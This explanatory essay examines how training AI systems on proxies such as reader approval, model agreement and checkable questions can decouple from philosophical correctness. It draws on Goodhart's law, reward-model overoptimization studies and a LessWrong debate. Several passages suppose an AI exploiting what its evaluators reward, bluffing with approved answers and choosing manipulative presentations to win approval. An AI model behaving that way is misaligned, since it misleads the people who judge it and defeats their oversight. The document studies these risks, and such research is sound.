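# Optimizing AI Toward Checkable Proxies for Philosophical Correctness

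## What a proxy for philosophical correctness is, and how optimizing it can fail

A proxy is something measurable that people use in place of a goal that is harder to measure. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning, and funding bodies use citation counts as a proxy for good research. AI developers rely on proxies even more heavily, because training adjusts a system to raise some number, and someone has to choose that number. For chess the choice is easy, because the rules decide who won. But no procedure exists for marking answers right or wrong on questions such as whether animals have rights, or whether a person would survive the gradual replacement of their brain. A developer who wants a system that is good at such questions has to train or test it on something else and hope that this correlates with being right. That hope may be reasonable at first, but training hard on a proxy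 can break the correlation that made it useful.

### Two readings of "correct"

In many fields, claims can eventually be tested. Programmers can run a program, a proof checker can check each line of a formal proof, and astronomers can see whether a predicted eclipse occurs. Philosophers have partial checks. They can show that a conclusion does not follow from its premises, that two principles contradict each other, or that a definition gives an absurd result in an imagined case. These checks do not settle which premises to accept, and lasting disagreements are mostly about premises. To choose premises, philosophers usually compare their judgements about particular cases with general principles that would explain those judgements, revising whichever seems weaker until the two fit. This state is called reflective equilibrium. Two careful people can reach different equilibria, and the method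 offers no further step for deciding between them.

Philosophical correctness can mean giving an answer that matches a fact, whatever anyone thinks of it, or giving the answer that people would endorse after careful reflection. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* adopts the second standard for AI systems.

How well human endorsement tracks philosophical correctness depends on what correctness is. Endorsement is a person's judgement that an answer is good, given as a rating, a preference or an approval. If there is a fact of the matter, endorsement is evidence about it only to the extent that people can detect that fact, and whole societies once approved of slavery. If correctness is what people would endorse on reflection, then today's endorsement is an early, rough sample of the target itself, which brings it closer to the target but still leaves a gap. A rater who spends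 two minutes on an answer may reverse the verdict after two months, different people may reach different conclusions on reflection, and a persuasive AI system can influence the reflection that is supposed to judge its answers.

### Four proxies, and the layperson's version of the problem

Four proxies recur in proposals for making AI systems trustworthy on philosophical questions. The first is performance on checkable questions, which have a known or verifiable answer and resemble open philosophical ones. For example, philosophers long puzzled over whether an infinite collection can be the same size as a part of itself, and the question now has an answer in set theory. A developer could train a system on settled puzzles like this and hope that the skill carries over to personal identity. The second is legible argument, written so that a less capable reader can check it. A developer might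 require a system to defend its view of euthanasia in numbered steps, each short enough for a student or a smaller model to accept or reject. The third is agreement between models. If four systems out of five answer that a perfect copy of a person is a different person, the developer treats that answer as more likely to be correct. The fourth is endorsement, as when readers compare two answers about free will and mark the better one. Because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, developers usually gather a limited number and use them to train a reward model, which predicts human ratings. Those predictions then serve as the training signal.

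Non-experts face a version of this problem when they decide which experts to trust. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice with no opinions in a field worth relying on can justifiably trust one of two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the two experts give, the agreement of other experts with one side, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including the credentials they award), signs of interest or bias, and the two experts' track records.

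Track records correspond to checkable questions, and Goldman thinks they may be a novice's best source of evidence. He calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot tell whether it is true and exoteric if the novice can, and he points out that the same statement can change from one to the other. The statement that an eclipse will occur over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130 is esoteric now but will be exoteric to anyone standing in Santa Fe that day. Someone whose esoteric statements repeatedly turn out to be true has earned trust. Philosophical claims rarely become exoteric, so a system's record has to come from related questions, and we cannot tell from the record alone whether those questions are similar enough to the philosophical ones.

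Goldman distinguishes two ways a listener can gain justification from an argument. Sometimes the listener becomes justified in believing the premises and in believing that they support the conclusion. More often, a novice can only judge the experts' performance, for example by inferring that an expert who rebuts every point knows more than an opponent who rebuts none. Legible arguments aim to give readers the first kind of justification. When they fail, readers fall back on judging performance, and Goldman warns that quickness and smoothness are poor indicators of expertise because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who argues that demeanour is least trustworthy where there is a lucrative market for it. Training a system on its readers' approval similarly rewards a convincing manner.

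Goldman gives a short calculation of how much agreement among experts should count. Let H be the disputed claim and X an expert who believes it. The novice should multiply the odds on H by the probability that X would believe H if it were true, divided by the probability that X would believe it if it were false. A second believer, Y, adds another factor: the probability that Y believes H given that X does and H is true, divided by the probability that Y believes H given that X does and H is false. If Y merely copies X, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is also 1 and any number of copyists would add no evidence. The same holds for an imperfect follower who is as likely to accept X's errors as X's true beliefs. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this argument is not true in general and that Goldman's proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even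 so, when two models trained on much the same text agree, it is natural to ask Goldman's question of whether one would have caught the other's mistake.

The remaining items on the list match the proxies less closely. Endorsement by specialists resembles appraisal by meta-experts, but approval by ordinary users is not on the list, since Goldman's novice by definition lacks the knowledge to judge. None of the four proxies corresponds to evidence of bias, which Goldman illustrates with a study that found that 5% of drug-company-funded reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, against 38% of those with nonprofit funding. For an AI system, the closest equivalent to a funding disclosure is a description of the signal its developer trained it on. Some philosophers doubt the whole enterprise, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* recommends giving it up.

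### How pressure breaks a proxy

Goldman's experts held their opinions before a novice assessed them, whereas an AI developer can shape answers to fit the indicator, either by generating thousands and keeping the ones that score well or by adjusting the system until it produces little else. Optimization pressure is how hard a developer trains or selects a system to raise a score. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people optimize it. Decoupling is the resulting weakening of the link between proxy and correctness.

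In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that optimizing a metric can fail, which often occur together. In their setup, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold on M.

In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus random noise. If a journal editor ranks 500 essays on free will by one referee's mark, the top essay is probably good, but the referee probably also happened to like its style, so its real quality will on average be lower than the mark suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable for any inexact metric, but it is also the mildest variant. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking a basketball team on height alone and suggests that ordinary Bayesian discounting of high scores can handle it.

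Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection on a metric leads to cases where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. In ordinary philosophical writing, essays that answer more objections are usually better. But a system under pressure to raise this number might produce essays that answer three hundred objections, most of them trivial, and the correlation was not established from essays like those. The relationship may fail because it was only ever approximately right, or because things work differently past some point. This failure is harder to foresee than regressional error because it happens suddenly.

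Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes a proxy without changing what normally produces it. Careful thought leads a philosopher both to better answers and to more qualified prose, so qualified prose is a fair sign of careful thought. A system trained to add qualifications will produce them without the careful thought. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who raises pupils' grades directly, so that the grades no longer measure learning.

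In the adversarial variant, someone else with different aims exploits the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (supposedly historical) case of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. Suppose an institute licensed AI advisers on ethics according to how many other models agreed with them. A developer who wanted the licence could either train the adviser to imitate those models or release more models that imitate the adviser, without learning anything about ethics. The system itself could also be the adversary if it had its own aims and could tell which answers its evaluators reward.

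### The best of 100 answers

Simple arithmetic shows what is lost in the mildest form of optimization. A developer has a system write 100 answers to one philosophical question, scores each by some proxy, and keeps the top scorer. Assume that scores and correctness both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, though nobody could observe correctness in practice.

The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score exceeds a typical score by about that amount. Its correctness is half its score plus a remainder that is independent of the score. Since the developer looked only at scores, the winner's remainder is zero on average. The winner is therefore, on average, about 1.25 standard deviations more correct than a typical answer. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) prove the general rule in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*: for any number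 of candidates, the expected gain in correctness equals the correlation times the gain in score.

An answer 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in correctness is better than roughly nine in ten of the others, but its score is twice as far above the mean, and this gap widens as the developer chooses from more answers. With 10,000 answers, the highest-scoring one is about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean in score and about 1.9 in correctness. The developer would need something like two million answers to get from this proxy what a perfect one would deliver from 100.

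Under these assumptions, correctness keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. For correctness to stop rising or fall, a further assumption is needed. Reddy and Karmakar note that their bell-curve model cannot produce a decline unless the proxy is wrong in some more systematic way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur.

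If, in the same example, one answer in a thousand contains a rhetorical trick that adds five standard deviations to its score and nothing to its correctness, the overall correlation falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. Among 100 answers, at least one contains a trick about one time in ten, and the expected correctness of the highest-scoring answer is still around 1.1. Among 1,000, a trick is more likely to be present than absent, and an answer with one nearly always scores highest, so expected correctness drops to about 0.7. At 10,000 it is hardly better. If the tricks tended to come with worse answers, it would drop further. Someone who measured the correlation on a few dozen answers would see no sign of this.

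### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reward-model experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, is the classic measurement of how far one can optimize against a reward model before real quality suffers. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges and defined what counted as good. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions and always marked the one it scored higher as preferred. The team used these labels to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as in the example above. Reinforcement learning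 gradually changes the model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

They measured optimization by how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model. The standard quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions of answers and grows as they separate; for best-of-n it is log n − (n−1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100. With d as the square root of this divergence and R as the gain in gold score, the curves that fitted were

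- for best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. In both, α sets the early gain and β the later damage. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and past d = α/β the selected answers are worse than unselected ones, by the gold model's standard. The team chose the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at n = 60,000, which makes it a genuine prediction. Larger proxies had smaller β, so they withstood more pressure. More training comparisons helped too, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance.

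Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to Manheim and Garrabrant's variants. Normally distributed regressional error lowers the early slope but cannot make the curve fall, so they attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which answers drift outside the range on which the proxy was trained. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to act strategically, and they caution against extrapolating to models that can.

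Later work has found a similar pattern, with some differences in detail. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, although a plain quadratic in d fits about as well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They conclude that, with M comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, the gain grows with the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Once K passes log M, further optimization gains nothing and may do harm. A plateau can therefore arise without any long tail, because the comparisons contain a limited amount of information. Doubling the plateau takes roughly the fourth power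 of the number of comparisons, which is a problem for philosophy, where careful judgements are scarce.

The original study has a more basic limit for philosophy, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The gold model stands in for the rater, so the experiment measures how a proxy drifts from the rater's verdicts but not how those verdicts differ from what people really intend or value. On open philosophical questions, the second gap may well be larger, so the curves describe only part of the risk.

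### Selection by a learned verifier and by execution

In September 2026, Reddy and Karmakar reported an experiment with no rater. The candidates were tiny computer programs, each a chain of operations such as "add one" or "square". For each of 60 tasks, a hidden program defined the right output for each input, and a candidate's true score was the share of eight test inputs it got right. One verifier ran the candidates. The other was a statistical model trained on 1,000 labelled examples per task to predict the score from surface features, such as which operations appeared next to each other. Each verifier picked the candidate it scored highest out of N.

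At N = 1, the average true score was 0.079 for both selection methods. With selection by execution, it rose steadily to 0.831 at N = 2,048. The learned verifier's own score for its picks also kept rising, but the true score of those picks peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.104 by N = 2,048, barely above that of a random draw.

Reddy and Karmakar then ran a larger replication with pre-registered criteria, in a space of about ten billion programs, and the collapse did not recur. Results with a weak verifier, whose scores correlated with the truth at about 0.5, plateaued, at 0.191 for N = 256 and 0.184 for N = 4,096. Results with a stronger verifier, with a correlation of about 0.77, kept improving up to N = 4,096, though the gain was a shrinking share of what execution would have achieved. All three outcomes thus occurred within one study, depending on the verifier and the domain. At N = 4,096,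 the weak verifier achieved only about a third of the gain from execution, while the rule in the best-of-100 example would have predicted half. The rule seems to overestimate the gain when a proxy has weaknesses that selection can exploit.

In an experiment with real training, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model learned to write code by optimizing its score from a fixed reward model. The reward rose from 0.44 to 0.62, while the share of tests its code passed peaked at about 0.62 and then fell to 0.06. Refitting the reward model every 25 steps on a tenth of the answers, scored by running the code, raised the final pass rate to 0.40. Refitting it on a language model's judgments of the code instead of test results gave 0.29. These figures come from a single run on a small model, so the ordering is more reliable than the sizes of the differences.

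Neither that repair nor the diagnosis is available in philosophy. Each of these experiments had an independent measure of correctness to show whether the proxy still tracked the truth. Gao and colleagues used a gold model, and Reddy and Karmakar ran programs. Without such a measure, researchers have only the proxy's curve, which goes up whether correctness is rising, flat or falling. A held-out check, which is never used as a training signal, gives a second curve, but in open philosophy that check is itself a proxy. Researchers can therefore demonstrate that a proxy has decoupled from correctness only where somebody already knows the answers or has an independent way to check them. Mathematics and programming offer such checks, but applying results from fields like these to philosophy requires a separate argument that the cases are alike.

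If the right answer is what people would endorse on reflection, a crude reference measure is at least conceivable. Researchers could give a group of people months to study the best arguments on every side, keep them away from the system under test, and compare their conclusions with its answers. This would be slow and would cover few questions. If the right answer is instead a fact that holds whatever people conclude, the group's verdict would be another proxy.

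## The dispute over training AI to give plausible philosophical answers

A developer who rewards an AI system when readers endorse its answers is training it to give plausible answers, meaning answers that seem likely to be right. Two commenters on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, disagreed about whether developers should do this and whether they have any choice. Their exchange is short and informal, but it contains the main arguments on both sides.

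### The theory that prompted the exchange

The comments appeared under *The Cognitive Theoretic Model of the Universe*, a review of a metaphysical theory of the same name. Malcolm Gladwell profiled the theory's inventor, Chris Langan, in *Outliers* as a man with an extremely high IQ and mediocre accomplishments. Langan describes reality as a language that configures and processes itself, and claims that his theory proves the existence of God. The reviewer repeatedly found a term puzzling and then felt they had understood something, but by the end still could not see how everything fitted together. The reviewer also mentions the theory's "high-IQ mystique", meaning that readers who do not follow it may conclude that they are not clever enough.

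In *Comment on ‘The Cognitive-Theoretic Model of the Universe’* (2024), a reader with a doctorate in programming languages describes a narrower test, a spot check of one passage in which Langan presents a "generative grammar". A grammar in the standard sense has a precise definition and a way to derive things from it. The reader found not even a rough account of what Langan's grammar derives, and judged the passage too informal to contain a mistake. A defender replied, in the thread under *The Cognitive Theoretic Model of the Universe*, that Langan does point to a precise structure but that most mathematicians lack the background assumptions needed to see it. The two agreed that a piece of ordinary formal mathematics drawn from the theory would be good evidence for it, and the defender was spending time and money to produce some.

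Another commenter saw the review as a preview of life in a few years, when people would struggle to evaluate elaborate philosophical systems from a superintelligent AI without knowing whether the AI was good at philosophy. The discussion then turned to training AI systems to give philosophical answers that sound plausible to humans.

### The objection, the reply and the rejoinder

One participant, unsure whether anyone had meant the idea seriously, opposed it because it would make the AI's competence harder to assess. Suppose a developer asks a new system whether a person would survive the gradual replacement of their brain. If the system has not been trained to convince readers, a convincing answer is some evidence of skill, while a muddled one is a warning sign. After such training, we should expect a convincing answer whether or not the system is skilled. The participant held this view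 tentatively, admitting to some confusion about the nature of philosophy and allowing that very good arguments could justify the training.

The reply began by asking, "How else will you train your AI?" The respondent went through five alternatives and held that each was either a slight variation on the same thing or unlikely to work:

- Imitation: train the system on a huge amount of human writing, then prompt or adjust it to write as human philosophers do. The respondent thought this a reasonable baseline but expected it to fall well short of useful answers without further optimization. It also optimizes for plausibility to some extent, because of the kind of answers that humans tend to give.
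- Confident cases: reward answers that sound extremely likely to be right on questions where people are confident, and hope that the skill generalizes to the rest.
- Consistency checks: reward answers that pass various tests of consistency. The respondent regarded this as plausibility in a particular form.
- Deep alignment: build a system that really does have the aims its developers intended and can report accurately on its own thinking, then simply ask it. The respondent doubted that anyone could do this, at least for the first very powerful systems.
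- A useful environment: use reinforcement learning in a setting where good philosophy helps the system achieve something else. This might make the system capable, but developers would still have to get it to use the ability when they ask a question, and the respondent had no idea what such a setting would look like.

The respondent concluded that everything ultimately optimizes for something like how good somebody thinks an answer is. Even a person working out an idea keeps the versions that seem right. On this view, nobody can avoid optimizing for plausibility altogether, but developers may be able to reduce the gap in ability between whoever optimizes and whoever judges. One person's thinking typically involves no gap, because the same mind proposes and judges. The gap is large when a superintelligent system proposes answers and a human judges them, and the respondent thought that avoiding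 such a gap would solve some of the core challenges.

In a rejoinder, the objector argued that people, including the judges, start out philosophically confused, and that the philosophy they come to find highly plausible depends on the path they take. The objector's examples were analytic philosophy (the style that dominates English-speaking universities), continental philosophy (which grew out of German and French thought), and the non-Western traditions. A system that learns to say what its readers find plausible could end up with any of several incompatible views.

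The objector therefore proposed training the AI without directly optimizing for plausibility, having an independent reason to expect it to be good at philosophy, and using plausibility only to detect errors. A wildly implausible answer would prompt developers to look for a fault in the training. The objector thought some of the respondent's alternatives, despite their problems, were better than directly optimizing for plausibility. The useful environment seemed especially interesting to the objector because researchers could train systems in many settings, see which produce something like philosophy, and look for patterns.

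The objector's plan depends on having that independent reason. The objector wrote that, ideally, people would first solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning works, and then design the AI and its training accordingly. Wei Dai, whom the research organisation Forethought describes as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and his contributions to AI safety, takes the same view. His *The argument from philosophical difficulty* (2019) sets out a range of scenarios. At one end, humanity gains vast philosophical knowledge before it develops its technology further. At the other, programmers build a solved metaphilosophy into an AI that then works on philosophical problems by itself. Dai considers none of them an easy solution.

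In a comment in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, Dai describes two ways to gain justified confidence in a superintelligent AI's philosophical answers. One is to understand philosophical reasoning as well as people now understand mathematical reasoning, and to build something like a formal proof checker for it. The other is for people to increase their intelligence and philosophical competence until they can verify the AI's reasoning themselves.

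### Is every training signal a form of plausibility?

The respondent's list supports a weaker claim than their conclusion. The respondent argued that imitation, confident cases and consistency checks amount to training for plausibility, but rejected deep alignment and the useful environment only because they seemed unlikely to work.

Formal proof is a clear counterexample to the general claim. A system can learn mathematics by writing proofs in a formal language while a program checks that each line follows by a permitted rule, so confident prose doesn't raise its score. People still use judgement to choose the axioms and rules, and to decide whether a formal statement captures the question they had in mind. But the rules are few, mathematicians chose them before training began, and many people have examined them. If readers instead rate every answer, training selects from thousands of answers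 whatever those readers will accept, including mistakes they fail to notice.

Similarly, a system that learns to forecast elections or the weather is scored on what happens. Someone had to judge that forecasting was worth training on, but a forecast doesn't score better for sounding plausible.

Neither example gives developers a proof checker for ethics, so they would have to judge for themselves whether skill at mathematics or forecasting had carried over. The respondent is therefore right that people must eventually decide whether a philosophical answer seems plausible, but wrong if the claim is that training has to reward plausibility. The objector's plan depends only on the second point, since it leaves judgements of plausibility until the end.

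Consistency checks fall somewhere in between. Suppose a system says that it is always wrong to cause avoidable suffering, that factory farming causes avoidable suffering, and that factory farming is not wrong. Once someone puts these claims into logical form, a program can flag the contradiction without relying on any view about animals. But a system that denies that anything is right or wrong will also pass, so choosing premises still depends on which ones seem right.

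The respondent's hedge "to some extent" matters for imitation, because a system that only copies human philosophers gains nothing by being more persuasive than they are. It faces only the pressure towards plausibility that authors, editors and readers have already applied. It will also copy the philosophers' mistakes, and somebody has to decide which philosophers it should imitate. Later training on readers' ratings could replace whatever good philosophy it had learned with arguments that look good.

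### What disagreement between traditions shows

If three traditions contradict each other on a question with one true answer, at least two of them are wrong, however plausible their followers find them. The objector's examples may overstate the conflict, because analytic and continental philosophers often work on different questions and may differ more in interests and style than in doctrine. Where traditions do contradict each other, this shows only that plausibility is weak evidence of truth.

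Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, only one of which is true, and three of them, including the true one, seem plausible to one tradition or another. An answer picked at random from all 100 has a 1% chance of being true, while one picked at random from the plausible three has a 33% chance. Plausibility rules out 97 answers but doesn't help in choosing among the remaining three.

Now suppose an AI generates 10,000 candidate answers, of which still only one is true, and readers still find about 2% of false answers plausible. About 200 false answers will seem plausible alongside the true one, so a plausible answer has only about a 0.5% chance of being true. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the objector's two arguments are stronger together than apart, because path-dependence makes plausibility weak evidence of truth, and training searches through so many answers that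 weak evidence becomes nearly useless.

Philosophers sometimes catch errors by asking whether a theory's verdicts seem right. William D'Alessandro, an academic philosopher who replied to Dai, mentions Wesley Salmon's account of causal explanation. Salmon held that a real causal process can transmit a mark. A scratch on a moving car travels with the car, whereas a bump in the road distorts the car's shadow only while the shadow passes over it. Salmon gave up the account after Philip Kitcher raised counterexamples. These tested the account by its plausibility, as the objector proposes, and required no experiment.

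Catching errors can still leave several plausible theories. Steven Byrnes, another of Dai's correspondents, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's estimates for theories of consciousness. Chalmers gives 10% to illusionism (consciousness as we usually conceive of it is an illusion), 30% to panpsychism (even basic physical things have some form of experience), 30% to dualism (consciousness is not physical), and the rest to something else. A persuasive system might make a less careful reader nearly certain of any one of these theories.

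Some disagreement may also have little to do with plausibility. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai describes morality as largely a status game, which people rarely discuss because doing so tends to lower their own status. He doubts that signalling explains disputes in areas like decision theory, because it is hard to see which group anyone would be showing loyalty to. Where status matters, as it may in ethics and politics, a system trained on readers' approval will learn their loyalties along with their judgements.

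If the correct answer is the one people would endorse on reflection, rival traditions may both be correct by their own standards, and the danger is that whoever controls how people reflect also controls the answer. Carlsmith describes an AI that can tell how a person's answer to a question would change with the way the AI presents it. If training rewards the AI for the person's approval, the AI has a reason to choose the presentation that leads to approval.

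Closing the gap between optimizer and judge, as the respondent suggested, would probably help against answers that exploit a weak judge. It would do less about path-dependence, because philosophers in every tradition judged their own ideas with their own minds and still came to disagree. A developer could remove the gap by using a copy of the AI as judge, but would then be relying on the competence they wanted to test.

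### Capability, disposition and the missing feedback

Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in his own name, distinguishes capability from disposition. A system has the capability if it is good at the sort of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection, and the disposition if it actually does philosophy that way when it could do it differently. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability by default, because a system better than humans at everything is also better at this. In his view, a superintelligence would know how humans would extend their ethics to an unfamiliar case, and the main difficulty would be making it act on that knowledge.

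The argument about capability is nearly true by definition, and it does not establish when the capability will arrive. Carlsmith accepts that the timing could matter for earlier systems, which developers may want to use for safety research. One question in Forethought's interview with Dai was whether the wisdom of the most advanced AIs will inevitably lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

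Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives three reasons for optimism. Philosophy needs no contact with the physical world, so AI could do it quickly. Superintelligent AIs could devise clever schemes for producing philosophically competent AIs. And AI can plausibly mimic whatever allows humans to know things about philosophy. But without experiments, AI could also make mistakes quickly, and a clever scheme helps only if someone can tell that it worked. The third reason seems the strongest, though an AI that mimics whatever gives humans philosophical knowledge might also reproduce whatever divides them into rival traditions.

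Carlsmith's distinction implies a second way plausibility training can do harm. A capable system could know what people would conclude after long reflection and still give them the answer they approve of today. Readers would find it hard to tell such a system from an incapable one that had learned to bluff.

He also explains why philosophy may be harder than other subjects where people cannot easily test claims. Evidence about a forecast eventually arrives, and developers can avoid the wait by grading short-range forecasts or old ones. Philosophy, and especially ethics, never gets such evidence, so researchers can watch a consensus form but cannot check whether it is right. In a reply to Dai, Vladimir Nesov adds that scientists can often put their reasoning into a form that others can check, while philosophers have to go long stretches without doing so, which lets errors build up.

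Carlsmith thinks it is plausible that some of philosophy, especially ethics, has no objectively correct method and depends on contingent features of human beings. Teaching it might then be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching mathematics. This is a reason not to train AI only on signals that exclude human judgement. A system trained only on proofs and forecasts might reason very well and still apply the concept of cruelty to new cases in ways no human would accept.

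His approach therefore combines several kinds of signal. Developers would train on examples of first-rate human philosophy, preferably by people who had to decide how a principle applied to a real case. They would also train related abilities, such as logic, calibrated forecasting and legal analysis. Since judging good philosophy is often easier than writing it, they would draw on the best human evaluators and add scalable oversight, which covers techniques for supervising systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. They would study how the resulting systems generalize, for example by letting them reflect on their own ethical views in a contained setting. They would also use transparency tools to examine how a system reaches its answers, and use AI to help with all of this work.

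The objector would presumably welcome the related abilities and oppose training on evaluators' verdicts. The objector could use the transparency tools and the generalization studies to test for errors, provided developers do not also train against them. Carlsmith does not say in this essay which signals developers should keep out of training, although the objector's plan depends on that choice.

### Is a theory of philosophical method too much to ask for?

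In his Effective Altruism Forum comment, Dai writes that problems about values seem to need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy "so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it". But convincing everyone is itself a standard of plausibility. Dai could answer that people would be judging one theory of method, slowly and among themselves, without a stronger mind optimizing the theory to persuade them. That answer would be weaker if AI systems had helped to write the theory.

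Several of Dai's correspondents think the demand is misplaced. Noosphere89 complains that philosophers often attack problems "in far too much generality" and without experiments. The commenter thinks the technical task is to make an AI reliably follow whatever goals people give it, and that this needs no philosophical progress. Seth Herd holds that ethics is ultimately a matter of preference, that game theory and science cover the rest, and that people can contemplate the long-term future once powerful AI is in good hands. Mark Xu would also postpone the philosophically confusing questions and meanwhile keep humanity's options open through AI control, a set of methods for safely getting work out of systems that may not be trustworthy.

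Carlsmith partly agrees with them. He thinks people do not need to solve philosophy now, or even know what procedure would solve it, as long as they take the next few steps well. But he doubts that every question can wait, and his main example is manipulation. Philosophers have no well-developed account of where acceptable persuasion ends and manipulation begins. AI systems that can predict people's reactions will constantly face hard cases, and they cannot always ask for guidance, because explaining the case may itself sway the person. They therefore need a good understanding of manipulation from the day they start talking to people.

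The same example is a problem for Noosphere89's narrower goal. If a user tells an AI to help them think through euthanasia without manipulating them, the AI needs a view about what counts as manipulation to follow the instruction reliably.

Dai and Carlsmith also disagree about what trustworthy AI help with easier work would achieve. Dai expects controlled AI systems to solve the parts of alignment that are easy to verify, leaving the philosophically confusing parts as the bottleneck. Carlsmith hopes that automated empirical research will yield much better ways to evaluate conceptual work, including philosophy.

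### Questions left to experiment

Researchers can test parts of this dispute in fields where they know the answers:

- Does training on questions with known answers make a system better at judging philosophical arguments? If not, the objector's plan loses its most practical source of an independent reason for trust.
- Does a system that learns to write for a weaker checker become easier to check, or better at hiding errors? The respondent's concern about the gap in ability predicts trouble as the system pulls ahead of its judge.
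- When approval is the training signal, does accuracy rise with it, stall or fall? A close and lasting link would weaken the objector's case.
- Do separately trained models make different mistakes, or is their agreement worth no more than that of Goldman's copyists?
- How many times can developers act on the result of a test before they are, in effect, training on it? The objector's plan has them look for a fault whenever an answer seems implausible, and if they revise the system until its answers seem fine, they have optimized for plausibility after all.

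## Training on checkable questions: reasoning models as judges of philosophical arguments

The objector on LessWrong wanted an independent reason to expect an AI system to be good at philosophy, and skill on checkable questions is the most practical candidate. AI companies train their models heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can mark each answer, and the resulting "reasoning models" work through a problem at length before they answer. If that skill carries over, these models should also be better at telling good philosophical arguments from bad ones. Testing this requires a measure of argument quality, and *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) provides one, with 951 critiques rated by hand.

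### Why the raters judged arguments

Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if nobody has an answer to check against or an agreed method for finding one, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Questions about free will, consciousness and most of ethics are conceptual. Many subjects include both conceptual and non-conceptual questions. In voting theory, for example, whether a list of requirements for a voting rule contradicts itself is a mathematical question, but which requirements a good rule should meet is a conceptual one.

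The raters judged arguments, which are easier to judge than conclusions, so they did not have to say which philosophical views are true. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the best action is the one that produces the most good overall. Bob could reply that our moral reactions to some cases depend on more than consequences, or that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that both replies are sensible, that the first attacks something more central, and that the second hardly matters if Alice limited her claim to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues admit that they have no theoretical justification for the idea that arguments are easier to judge. Their evidence is that philosophers have settled few of their large disputes, yet both sides often accept the same arguments as important, and textbooks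 mostly teach arguments.

Each entry pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of it. The positions come from books, blogs, coursework and other sources, and language models wrote 478 of the critiques. The raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

- centrality: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false
- strength: how far the critique refutes those claims
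- correctness: how much of what the critique says is true
- clarity: whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning
- dead weight: how much of it has no bearing on the position
- single issue: whether it sticks to one objection
- overall: roughly strength times centrality, adjusted for insight, precision and errors

Six people rated the critiques. Emery Cooper rated 946 and the other five together supplied 512 ratings, so she was the only rater for more than 400 critiques. To see how much the choice of rater mattered, the group rated 52 critiques independently and then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. They agreed to change a rating only for a reason about the argument itself. Almost every large disagreement shrank to 0.3 or less, and on one critique the raters nearly agreed about its strength despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was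 true.

Three large disagreements remained. One concerned the claim that only interference by other people can make someone unfree. The critique of this claim is that a person born without legs and a person whose government removes their legs at birth are both unfree to walk. Its overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on how compelling each rater found the comparison. Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments substantially reduces subjectivity but doesn't remove it, and they acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. Raters from another philosophical tradition might also converge after eight hours of discussion, but on different scores.

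### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that nobody can derive a claim about what ought to be from purely factual premises. One position in the dataset claims to do so:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought, morally speaking, to marry Madeline.

The first premise describes what someone believes and the second describes whether her beliefs are true, so both look factual. The conclusion follows from them.

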